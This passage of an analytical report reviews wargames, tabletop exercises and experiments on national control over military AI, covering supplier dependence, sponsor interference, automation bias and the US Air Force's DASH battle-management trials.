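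Repeating the game does not solve every problem. Tecott doubts that players face anything like the stress of leaders responsible for millions of lives, and asks whether findings from one scenario would carry over to another. After 84 plays, the ministry would know a good deal about how its officers handle this particular crisis in calm conditions. It could test whether the finding carries over by running a second, smaller series in which the ministry loses the model because of a bankruptcy rather than a government's decision.

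### Sponsors

The people who pay for a game often want a particular result. In the invented case, the directorate that chose the foreign model would like the game to show that losing it is manageable. A rival office that wants money for a domestic model would prefer the game to show a disaster. Either could get the result it wants without falsifying anything, the directorate by asking for an easier fallback task and the rival office by asking for a longer outage.

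*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes how sponsors, the game director's superiors and senior players interfere with games. Downes-Martin once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing in it, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had commissioned it. In another game, a senior leader and a member of the sponsor's staff forced changes halfway through, so the analysts could no longer compare events before and after the changes. The same interference after play 30 of the air-defence series would leave the ministry with two small experiments instead of one adequate one.

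His main remedy is to meet the sponsor in person early on. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why, why the sponsor does not have it already, and when the sponsor is due to leave the post. The third question tends to reveal hidden agendas and earlier failed attempts. The fourth matters because officers change jobs every year or two, and a report that arrives after its sponsor has left may influence nobody. At one such meeting, the sponsor flatly contradicted his own staff about the game's most important objective.

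Organizers should explain the game's design to senior players before they join and ask them to agree to play it unchanged. If a senior player still insists on a change during play, the director can explain how it would damage the game, comply if ordered to, and record in the report who asked for the change and what effect it had. Knowing that the request will be recorded may discourage some players from making one.

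Downes-Martin wants the gaming organisation to have funds that the sponsor does not control and directors whose careers do not depend on the result. He cites research on scientific fraud, which found three conditions in nearly every case: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in fields where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three conditions can be present in a one-off wargame. A repeated game with written rules makes the third less of a problem, because another team can play it again.

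Rubel doubted that good design alone could restrain sponsors when large budgets and careers were at stake, and proposed an inspector general for wargames. A mid-sized state could give a similar job to its audit office. Before the first play, the organisers would give the auditors the claim, the main measure, the umpires' book and the planned number of plays. The auditors would then receive the full log and every design change directly, so the directorate could not quietly shelve a result it disliked or replace the analysis with a hasty, favourable summary.

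## What exercises have shown about dependence on suppliers and allies

Governments have published almost nothing about exercises in which officers, such as those planning air defence, lose access to a foreign AI model partway through and must plan without it. The closest public exercises dealt with cloud hosting, criminal misuse of an AI model, cyber defence and disinformation. None of them is known to have given players a military AI system and then taken it away, so any lesson about national control over such systems is an inference.

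The Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, searched procurement records and defence ministry websites in Britain and the 27 EU states. As Dawn reported, the researchers found that national security systems in 23 of the 28 countries seemed to rely on American technology, and they judged 16 countries to be at high risk from a US "kill switch". Microsoft was the largest supplier, with systems in use at defence agencies in 19 countries, according to Euronews (2026). Such records don't show which tasks ministries could no longer do if the service stopped.

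Past cases are little help in estimating the danger of a government cutting off service. Christakis wrote in *When Governments Pull the Plug* (2025) that orders to suspend core digital services were rare and had always been narrow. The American directive of June 2026, which barred every foreign national from two AI models, was much broader.

### Four allies and a neutral power's cloud

In September 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held a four-hour tabletop exercise in London. The 13 participants came from government and industry, including several American "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest commercial clouds. RUSI's *Cloud Interoperability Between Allies During Crisis* describes how the exercise went.

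Each player represented one of four allied countries. Countries One to Three had moved similar shares of their data and services to the cloud, while Country Four ran everything on its own premises. The cloud companies belonged to a neutral power, the Federation. The organisers split the players into three groups, each with members from all four countries, and told them to fear that a much larger neighbour, Moskva, would invade in a year. Each group had to link the four countries' systems well enough for the countries to fight together.

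The groups began with different plans. Group One placed many small data centres with the forces in advance and passed laws to move data to the commercial cloud in a crisis. It would therefore rely on the Federation most heavily when the Federation's goodwill mattered most. Group Two drew up a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternative, contingency and emergency ways of doing the same task. It started with the commercial cloud and fell back on the countries' own servers. The group also wanted "data embassies", which hold a state's data on servers in another country. Group Three concentrated on shared standards and tried to move quickly without depending too much on the Federation.

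Halfway through the first session, the organisers announced large, sporadic outages in the commercial cloud. The outages seemed to result from both hostile activity and misconfiguration, and nobody had yet established who was responsible. In response, Group Two decided to build up a "cottage industry" of cloud providers in its own countries.

The second session was set a year later, when Moskva invaded. The Federation stayed neutral and had not blocked anything, but the organisers warned that it might forbid particular uses, such as choosing targets for long-range strikes into Moskva. Group One built encrypted networks between the countries and tried to persuade the cloud companies to keep its most important services running. Group Two sent liaison officers to each ally as a stopgap and set up a system in which each country vouches for its own users and the others accept its word. Group Three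 scattered its command posts and data centres and discussed only survival.

Finally, Moskva began missile strikes on infrastructure and stepped up its attacks on the allies' shared identity systems, which determine who may log in and what they may do. Group Two had built its plan around identity, so these attacks put much of that plan at risk. The groups looked for more hosting abroad and considered going back to analogue radio. RUSI records no ruling on whether the attacks succeeded.

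### How Country Four became useful

At the start, most players regarded Country Four as the biggest obstacle. Its servers did not fit easily with the others' clouds, and most groups largely left it out of their decisions on common standards, planning to inform it afterwards. The outages led these groups to use Country Four's servers as a failsafe for the whole alliance, without asking it to move to the cloud. Group Three put its first data embassies there and then copied them to the other countries.

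Country Four's servers could be worth having even if they were less reliable than the cloud. Suppose the cloud has a 5% chance of being down at a critical hour, and Country Four's servers have a 20% chance. Three allies that all rely on the same cloud have a 5% chance of losing access to every copy at once, however many they keep there. If they keep another copy on Country Four's servers and the two systems fail independently, the chance of losing access to both is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%.

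These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence may not hold in a war, because one attack on the power grid could bring down both Country Four's servers and everybody's connection to the cloud. The missile strikes also changed which location was safer. Enemy missiles can reach a server at home but not one in the Federation, where the danger is instead an order from a foreign government. By the end, groups were trying to persuade the Federation to host their data embassies. A state that rehearses for only one of these dangers may put all its copies where the other can reach them.

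For a military AI system, the equivalent of Country Four would be an ally that still runs an older model on its own machines or does the task by hand. But RUSI's players stored data, which is much easier to share than a skill. The ally would also need enough staff and computing power to do the other three countries' work.

### Sovereignty as a peacetime luxury

Several players said that debates about sovereignty and classification were luxuries of peacetime. They distinguished sovereignty over territory from sovereignty over hosting, and were willing to give up more sovereignty over hosting as the threat to their territory grew. Most also expected governments to lower the secrecy classification of important systems in a war so that allies could use them. After the invasion, all three groups gave less weight to national requirements.

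They often cited Ukraine, which moved data to commercial clouds, and its experience gives their view some support. In a companion paper on European cloud adoption, RUSI credits cloud hosting with keeping Ukraine's government registries and battlefield systems available despite cyber and physical attacks. But Ukraine's main suppliers came from countries that wanted it to survive, whereas the Federation was neutral.

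The players may also have found sovereignty easier to give up because, in the events that RUSI reports, the Federation never used its power to block their targeting for long-range strikes. If the organisers had imposed the block on the second day of the invasion, Group One's ministers would have had working computers that they could not use to hit the enemy's airfields. They might then have decided that they needed some control over hosting to survive. The block would have been a failure of constraint, one of the eight elements of national control, even though access continued.

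The players discussed the political pressure on cloud companies over the Israeli military's use of their services. RUSI cites a CNN report from the same month that Microsoft had ended services to the Israeli military after an investigation into mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft made that decision without an order from its government.

One group negotiated with the cloud companies during the crisis, and its members later wished they had settled terms with the companies and the Federation beforehand. This is probably the exercise's most useful finding for a defence ministry, since the ministry can act on it this year. The fictional ferry crisis revealed a similar lack of preparation, as nobody knew whom to call at the supplier.

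### How much weight the exercise can bear

The thirteen participants worked in three groups of four or five, so one person usually played each country, with no parliament, rival ministries or tired staff to deal with. RUSI acknowledges that this made cooperation unrealistically easy, as did limiting the alliance to four members who all faced the same invasion at once. In a real war, a NATO member far from the fighting might value control over its data more than an ally under bombardment would.

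RUSI discloses that Microsoft paid for the exercise. A cloud company has an interest in the conclusion that sovereignty matters less in wartime. Microsoft's competitors were also present, and nobody raised the danger of becoming locked in to one supplier, which could reflect who was there as much as what matters in a crisis. But RUSI also concluded that states are vulnerable when their suppliers' home government has different priorities, and that an ally with its own servers makes the alliance safer. Neither conclusion helps to sell cloud services, so the funding is a reason for caution about the "luxury" finding in particular.

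The organisers asked for "joint operational effect" but did not define it or set a measure of success, and RUSI says that comparing the groups was difficult. Nobody can therefore say whether Group Two's fallback plan worked better than Group Three's dispersal. It would have helped to measure time, such as how many hours each group needed to restore a shared map after an outage.

RUSI's exercise covered the hosting of a defence ministry's data and services, not combat systems or AI. Cloud hosting is still relevant to military AI because a model running in a cloud stops when the cloud does. But a model may behave differently after an outage, whereas a storage service normally returns the same files, and the exercise did not examine that possibility.

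Its finding about politics is better supported. Most of the players were engineers and architects, and several had expected to discuss technical matters, but they spent most of their time on policy because they could not settle the technical questions before the policy ones. People with their background seem more likely to overstate the importance of technical questions than of political ones.

### When the supplier is the state's own

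In three table-top exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, officials faced a fictional AI model that their own state had backed. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Each exercise had 15 to 20 senior officials, more than RUSI had in all three of its groups.

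The exercises used RAND's "Day After" method. Officials play the members of a cabinet or a similar committee in a crisis that has already begun. They have to agree on a response, and the organisers then move the crisis on to another turn. They also discuss what the government should have prepared beforehand. RAND has also used the method for more extreme scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one called "Robot Insurgency" with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. The method lets officials practise making decisions with colleagues from other departments but, like most tabletop exercises, it has no opponent who can exploit a bad decision.

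In the European scenario, which was civilian, criminals were using a fictional advanced model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, which gave it some leverage. But if ministers restricted the model, they would be admitting that their own oversight had failed and damaging a company they had presented as a national asset.

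In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appeared with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning its developer had published the trained model for anyone to download and run. The leverage from the first turn no longer helped, because pressing FlowGPT's developer would not affect copies of a different model on other people's computers.

The cabinets had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves. They relied on the developer's voluntary risk assessments, which might be biased, and knew only what the developer chose to share. They also lacked an agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They discussed remedies including independent technical experts and the use of public money and procurement contracts as leverage to obtain more information.

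Some of this ignorance may have been written into the scenario. If the organisers told the players that nobody could evaluate the model, the exercise shows how officials behave without independent advice, but not that Germany or France would lack it. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercise, also evaluates models itself, so the exercise's attention to the need for evaluation is unsurprising. However, the finding has some outside support from CEPA, a Washington think tank, which argues that Europe has legal authority over AI but lacks a body, like the British institute, that companies and security agencies would trust to test sensitive models.

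A defence ministry without its own experts would be in the same position if it asked a supplier whether somebody had tampered with its software. A domestic supplier would not necessarily be more candid than a foreign one. Building a model at home also has an often overlooked disadvantage, because the government might be more reluctant to switch off a model it had paid to develop than one it had rented.

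RAND's players worried that nobody could control the open-weight model after its release. A defence ministry with a downloaded copy would welcome this, because no foreign government could withdraw the model, but the ministry's enemies could also study it for weaknesses.

The RAND exercises are better evidence than RUSI's in one respect, because Shamir and colleagues found that the same issues dominated discussion in three countries. But the players discussed the same scenario each time, which tends to produce similar concerns, and none of them had to decide whether to use a weapon.

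### Companies invited as helpers

Two months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the US Army invited 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for an AI tabletop exercise. They came from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies. The event on 27 April lasted half a day, according to the US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

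In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary used AI to attack the Army's networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools could help and how to deal with old equipment and mismatched networks. It hoped to begin trials of promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

The Army's account describes the companies only as helpers. It does not mention a supplier refusing a task, suffering a breach or receiving a court order, even though the department had just ordered its staff to remove one supplier's products. The exercise was part of an effort to adopt AI faster. The Army had held an earlier one for about 15 chief executives in September 2025, which led to a programme for putting AI models into the field. An organiser with that purpose has little reason to ask what happens when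 the tools become unavailable.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said he took away 19 points for reflection and improvement, none of them a specific product. The Army did not list them, so some may have concerned dependence. It did treat its patchwork of networks as a vulnerability, which it surely is for a defender trying to protect them all at once. RUSI's players came to see an ally with mismatched systems as insurance. Both views can be right, so an army should find out which of its old systems still work as a fallback before replacing them.

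### Coordination among allies

Dependence on allies came up in a three-day exercise at NATO's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland, which NATO runs with Ukraine. Ukrainian specialists played Karti, an authoritarian state attacking its neighbour Perantsa, and NATO's team played Perantsa. The scenarios were a blackout, a flood and a hijacked banking system. In each, Karti posted large numbers of AI-generated messages on social media blaming Perantsa's government. One message, "Perantsa can't help, but Karti does," appeared on the government's own website.

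The two main accounts differ about what NATO won. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, says that NATO's teams successfully defended critical infrastructure in two of the three scenarios. The Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* describes a contest in public communication, in which a panel that included academics and disinformation specialists judged that Karti narrowly lost two scenarios. The newspaper's account is more specific about the judging. If it is right, the result is little evidence of whether NATO could keep critical infrastructure running.

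Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rötter, who directs the German armed forces' digitalisation centre, said the Ukrainians were more creative, faster and better at using AI. She thought they might have lost because their messages were inconsistent. A Ukrainian player objected that real Russian messages change every day. If the judges rewarded consistency, they may have marked Karti down for imitating Russia accurately.

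FDD also reports that NATO's teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require and struggled to align their responses across time zones, as some players had joined from home. It supports this with Rötter's remark that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". But she made the remark in the Financial Times to explain why Germany, whose military funded the exercise, wanted such practice, and the examples were Germany's own defence and interior ministries. The evidence for poor coordination inside the exercise is therefore weaker than FDD suggests, although the difficulty with time zones is plausible.

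In JATEC's exercise, the enemy used AI for propaganda, and nobody tested whether Perantsa controlled an AI system of its own. The result is most relevant to manipulation that works by changing what people believe. If Karti had claimed that Perantsa's targeting software was compromised, Perantsa's allies would have had to decide quickly, and together, whether to keep using its data.

NATO builds the need for allies into some of its exercises. An organiser of Cyber Coalition 2025, a large cyber-defence exercise, told The Record that no nation could "win the war" without communicating with others. The exercise is good training in cooperation, but it cannot show what a state would do if an ally stopped answering, because the designers intended cooperation to be the solution.

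### Rehearsals since June 2026

No government or armed force appears to have publicly reported an exercise since the June directive in which players lost a foreign model or cloud service, although the directive seemed to give European governments a reason to rehearse losing an American model. Ministries may have held some in secret, since an adversary would learn from published results how long they could cope. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), published in November by the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that European allies need to be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States.

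The nearest public event was a technical test by a supplier, AWS, which disconnected its European Sovereign Cloud from its global network for several hours on 24 October. According to ETN's *AWS todisti*, a Finnish report, AWS also turned off the system that passes limited operating data between the two. Traffic went over the public internet, and staff in the EU ran the service with their own hardware and software. AWS says customers' applications kept working normally.

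The test is useful evidence about one kind of failure, although it comes from the company selling the service. It does not show how the cloud would perform after three weeks without updates from America, or what its European managers would do if the US government gave their parent company an order. No minister had to choose what to shut down first. The test also covered only the cloud, and the developer of an American model running on it could still withdraw the model.

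Military exercises have given allies more practice with American AI. In Crossed Swords 2026, which NATO's cyber defence centre organised in Estonia, participants built and ran AI agents for cyber operations using OpenAI's Daybreak, a programme that gives approved defenders access to advanced models. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, the organisers emphasised human oversight. In its wider work with OpenAI, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, a month. Tucker (2026) reported in *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* that in September AWS had become the first cloud provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members.

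France has made some progress towards an alternative to foreign models. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes a plan to test a command system with AI and Berthier, a language model that the French Army developed for its staff officers. Officers who have practised with Berthier could use it if a foreign model became unavailable. They would still need to practise switching while their plans are half-finished in the old system and the enemy knows they have lost it.

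The table compares the exercises and the AWS test by what they can say about national control over military AI.

| Exercise or test | What it tested | What failed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUSI, September 2025 | Whether four allies could keep their data and networks usable through outages and an invasion | Players had not agreed terms with the suppliers or their government beforehand | Weak: relevant to continued access, but it had 13 players, no measure of success and no AI |
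| RAND Europe, published July 2026 | How officials handle the misuse of a state-backed model and then an open-weight rival | Cabinets could not check the developer's account and had no agreed crisis threshold | Moderate for reliance on a developer, with similar concerns in three countries; indirect for military use |
| US Army, April 2026 | Which existing AI tools could help defend Army networks | The Army published no specific failures | Very weak: the public account includes no loss of a supplier |
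| JATEC, reported June 2026 | How authorities communicate during crises and AI-generated disinformation | NATO's teams were slower and, according to FDD, poorly coordinated | Weak: relevant to allies and public belief, but the AI belonged to the enemy |
| AWS, October 2026 | Whether a European cloud runs when cut off from its parent's network | Nothing, according to AWS | Moderate for a network cut lasting hours; none for a model's withdrawal or a government's decisions |

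## What exercises have shown about human authority over machine advice

A state can keep its software running through an outage and still lose control of the decision it was meant to inform. If the minister in the ferry crisis has two minutes and approves whatever recommendation appears on the screen, she has lost the action element of national control. Researchers have studied this failure more directly than the loss of a supplier.

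### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a person to act on the system's bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. If officers defer to a system, an adversary who can alter its advice can steer a state's forces without interfering with the chain of command.

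The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even when they have evidence that it performs better than they do. This also weakens national control, though people who worry about military AI may find it reassuring. A minister who ignores a correct warning, perhaps because an adversary has spread doubts about the system, still has the authority to decide but loses the benefit of the system's advice.

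Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both killed people. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to a fault in automated target identification and partly to the crews' established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. A rule to distrust the machine would not have prevented that error, though it might have prevented the Patriot accidents.

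### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn's study is a survey experiment, not a wargame. Participants worked alone and had no opponent. In 2022, the researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had ten more, each lasting seven or ten seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct.

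People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a modest background, and 16% among those with the most. These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't show how often the advice misled people. Since "AI" was only a label on a random suggestion, the results depend little on what the technology could do in 2022, but they do depend on what people thought of it then, which has probably changed.

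In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

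The study's headline figures may overstate how often cadets rejected correct AI advice. The study reports that, across 516 trials, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and rejected correct advice in 44.4%, which would make aversion by far the larger problem. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 519 trials in total, so the 516 seem to include rounds in which the advice merely matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer may have counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

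Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The civilians barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is sensible as long as the system has not changed since its tests. If an adversary has tampered with it, its good test record will make officers more likely to follow the false advice. Consistent with this, earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of this kind with a system that was always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

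West Point trains its cadets to work with AI, but the experiment cannot show that this training caused the difference. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. None of the cadets had to fire at anything in the experiment. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

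A larger experiment, published in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to a real military decision. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a close replica of a military AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. More detailed information removed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

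This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve anything a computer proposes. But the experiment compared two sources of advice, and an officer who trusts a machine less than a colleague may still fail to notice when the machine is wrong. The finding about detail may also be less comforting than it looks, because if an enemy has corrupted the data behind a recommendation, the explanation may draw on the same data, giving officers more reasons to approve a bad strike. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

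The same person can make both errors. In a civilian experiment on checking facts online, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy the researchers found was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and send the doubtful ones to people. That could save a military staff a great deal of work, but if an enemy made the system confidently wrong, no person would review the case.

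### Games about a rival's machines

Unlike the surveys, wargames give players an opponent and consequences. However, the two best-known wargames on AI and escalation mostly tested how players would respond to a rival's machines. Both date from before 2025 and are now of historical interest, because their designers were imagining military AI that hardly existed.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, includes a game about a future conflict in East Asia. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, recounts its moves. China's AI advised sending a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this and could not tell what China intended. After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank. China then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines.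 The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in the game suggest that misunderstanding mattered at least as much as speed. People decided to sink the submarine after a series of attacks that China may have considered low-risk because they killed nobody. RAND also argued that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger. Japan and the United States mostly fought this way in the game, but doing so left China with the initiative. A government that slows its decisions to keep people in charge may therefore put itself at a military disadvantage.

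In an early move, the American side launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because China had not modernised its carriers enough to depend on the system. As with Country Four's old servers in the RUSI exercise, older technology served as a kind of fallback. This was one event in one game, though, and the crisis might have gone differently with other players.

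The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to be more systematic. Its *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two tabletop exercises held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised the fictional Green State in a crisis with Purple State, another nuclear power, over a small ally. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which knew how much AI Purple State used. Purple State followed a script that escalated over three rounds, from a diplomatic crisis to massive conventional strikes.

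In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups chose similar mixtures of diplomatic, economic and military measures. They also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war. The groups differed most clearly in the third round, when players who did not know their rival's AI capabilities favoured a more aggressive conventional response, which some called "escalating to de-escalate".

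CSIS found no other significant differences and took this as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation, but 29 players are too few to support that. The air-defence game needed 42 plays per condition to detect even a large effect, and CSIS had about 15 people in each group. The players also talked within their groups, so one persuasive person could have swayed half the sample. War on the Rocks calls small runs with uncontrolled variables "the norm in wargaming", and CSIS at least randomised its groups and acknowledged that it needed more observations.

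The exercise has a more basic limit as evidence about human authority. The AI was only described in a paragraph of an intelligence estimate, so no participant had to accept or reject a machine's advice. CSIS commented that no senior leader is likely to leave every decision to an algorithm in a crisis, which is a reasonable guess, but its games did not test it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a tabletop exercise on the risks of adding AI to nuclear command systems. Rautenbach cites it as a recent example of how structured simulations can produce insights, but notes that it was not an experimental wargame. He reports no findings from it, so his account doesn't show whether participants deferred to a machine. Schneider and colleagues' game about nuclear command is more concerning because some teams that feared a cyberattack chose to let machines decide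 whether to launch.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began trying out working AI tools with the people who direct air battles, in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

DASH 2, held in Las Vegas that summer, focused on choosing a weapon for a target that had already been identified. Six companies and one military team watched crews work, then spent two weeks building tools to help them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams without them. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department described their accuracy as "on par with human performance".

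Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiment, was less enthusiastic. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. That is about three times as many options, not 30 times as many, so he and the department were presumably counting different things. He also said that some of the machine's options would not work. For example, a tool might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The department said that only 70% of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, but added that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

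In DASH 3, held in September, the tools had the harder job of planning whole courses of action, such as getting a bomber to its target with the right refuelling and protection. Operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The human planners typically took 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

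In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons not to read the result as a clear win for the machines. The organisers had put the operators under stress and chosen problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of unclassified stand-in data, which the people tended to forget under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company behind the 97% result had also carefully cleaned and reformatted all the data beforehand. Planning a course of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

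The 97% figure therefore comes from the best of several tools, working on well-prepared data. It is weak evidence of how an average tool would perform with the incomplete and contradictory reports of a real war.

### What honest data cannot show

The public accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3 mention no attempt to feed the tools manipulated data. Organisers did watch for hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs, and Ohlund said they saw none in DASH 3. But a tool that doesn't hallucinate can still produce a bad plan from a false report.

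Suppose an enemy altered one figure in the 20 pages so that a useless jammer appeared to work nine times out of ten. A tool that applied every figure would build its plans around the jammer, and judges who checked the plans against the same document would rate them viable. A human planner who had forgotten the document but had used the jammer might do better. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that adversarial data can distort decisions in unpredictable ways, so a tool's score on accurate data doesn't reliably predict its score on corrupted data.

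Testing with unmanipulated data also conceals whether the officers are checking the plans. Suppose one officer approves every plan, while another catches half the bad plans but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. In the trial, 3% of the plans are bad, but in the war the share rises to 40% because an enemy has manipulated the data.

| Officer | Approved plans that are sound, honest data | Approved plans that are sound, manipulated data |
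|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 97% | 60% |
| Catches half the bad plans | 98% | 74% |

The trial would barely distinguish the two officers. It might even favour the first, who works faster and never rejects a good plan. In the war, the second officer would do much better, although she would probably catch fewer than half of the manipulated plans, because an enemy would try to make them look plausible.

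Practice with reliable data may also make officers less inclined to check the machine's advice. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told the Air Force that she had begun as a sceptic. After seeing the tools produce what she called "80% solutions", she trusted them more and used their plans as a starting point. Her response was reasonable given what she saw, but as far as the published accounts show, the experiment gave operators no practice at withdrawing their trust when the data turned bad.

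Some officers will refuse to use a tool at all. The War Zone describes a DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him. He had control of the machine and may have been right about the danger, but an air force would gain nothing from buying an assistant that all its pilots switched off.

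### When options arrive by the thousand

The Air Force argues that machines give commanders more options. Ohlund's example is a bomber that can approach a target by several routes, each with different risks and support needs. A machine can work out many such plans and keep them available as the situation changes, but a person still chooses which one to carry out. Captain Steven Mohan, who took part in DASH 2, said the tools improved performance "without losing operator judgment".

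This argument has some merit. A commander also has little control over the battle when her staff offer three hurried plans, of which one or two would work. If a machine offers ten plans and seven are sound, she has more real choices, provided she can tell which seven are sound.

Critics doubt that an officer will have time to question machine advice. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that human judgment risks becoming procedural when recommendations come faster than people can question them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger is people handing too much of their thinking to machines. An officer who had to review the 6,000 solutions from DASH 2 in the hour it took to produce them would have 0.6 seconds for each.

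An officer would not have time to review every plan, so software would rank them and show her the best few. This moves part of the decision into the ranking. If the supplier sets the ranking, or an enemy can influence it, she may choose freely among the plans she sees without learning that a better one was left out. A state that wants to keep control therefore has to decide for itself how the software ranks plans, and let officers look at the ones it left out.

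Targets differ from plans because a military might attack all of them. Shereshevsky compares human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that proposes 50 a day. The law of war permits attacks on such targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike them all. He fears that AI will remove this restraint even if every strike is legal. He presents this as a theoretical argument and says it is still unclear whether armies would cause much less destruction without the software.

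The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality concerns Israel's Lavender system in Gaza. Rautenbach repeats reports that officers spent as little as 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was male. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the system's use instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the commanders exercised their authority when they set those levels, and the officers approving targets were applying that policy. To judge whether people controlled the system, one would then need to examine how the commanders chose the levels.

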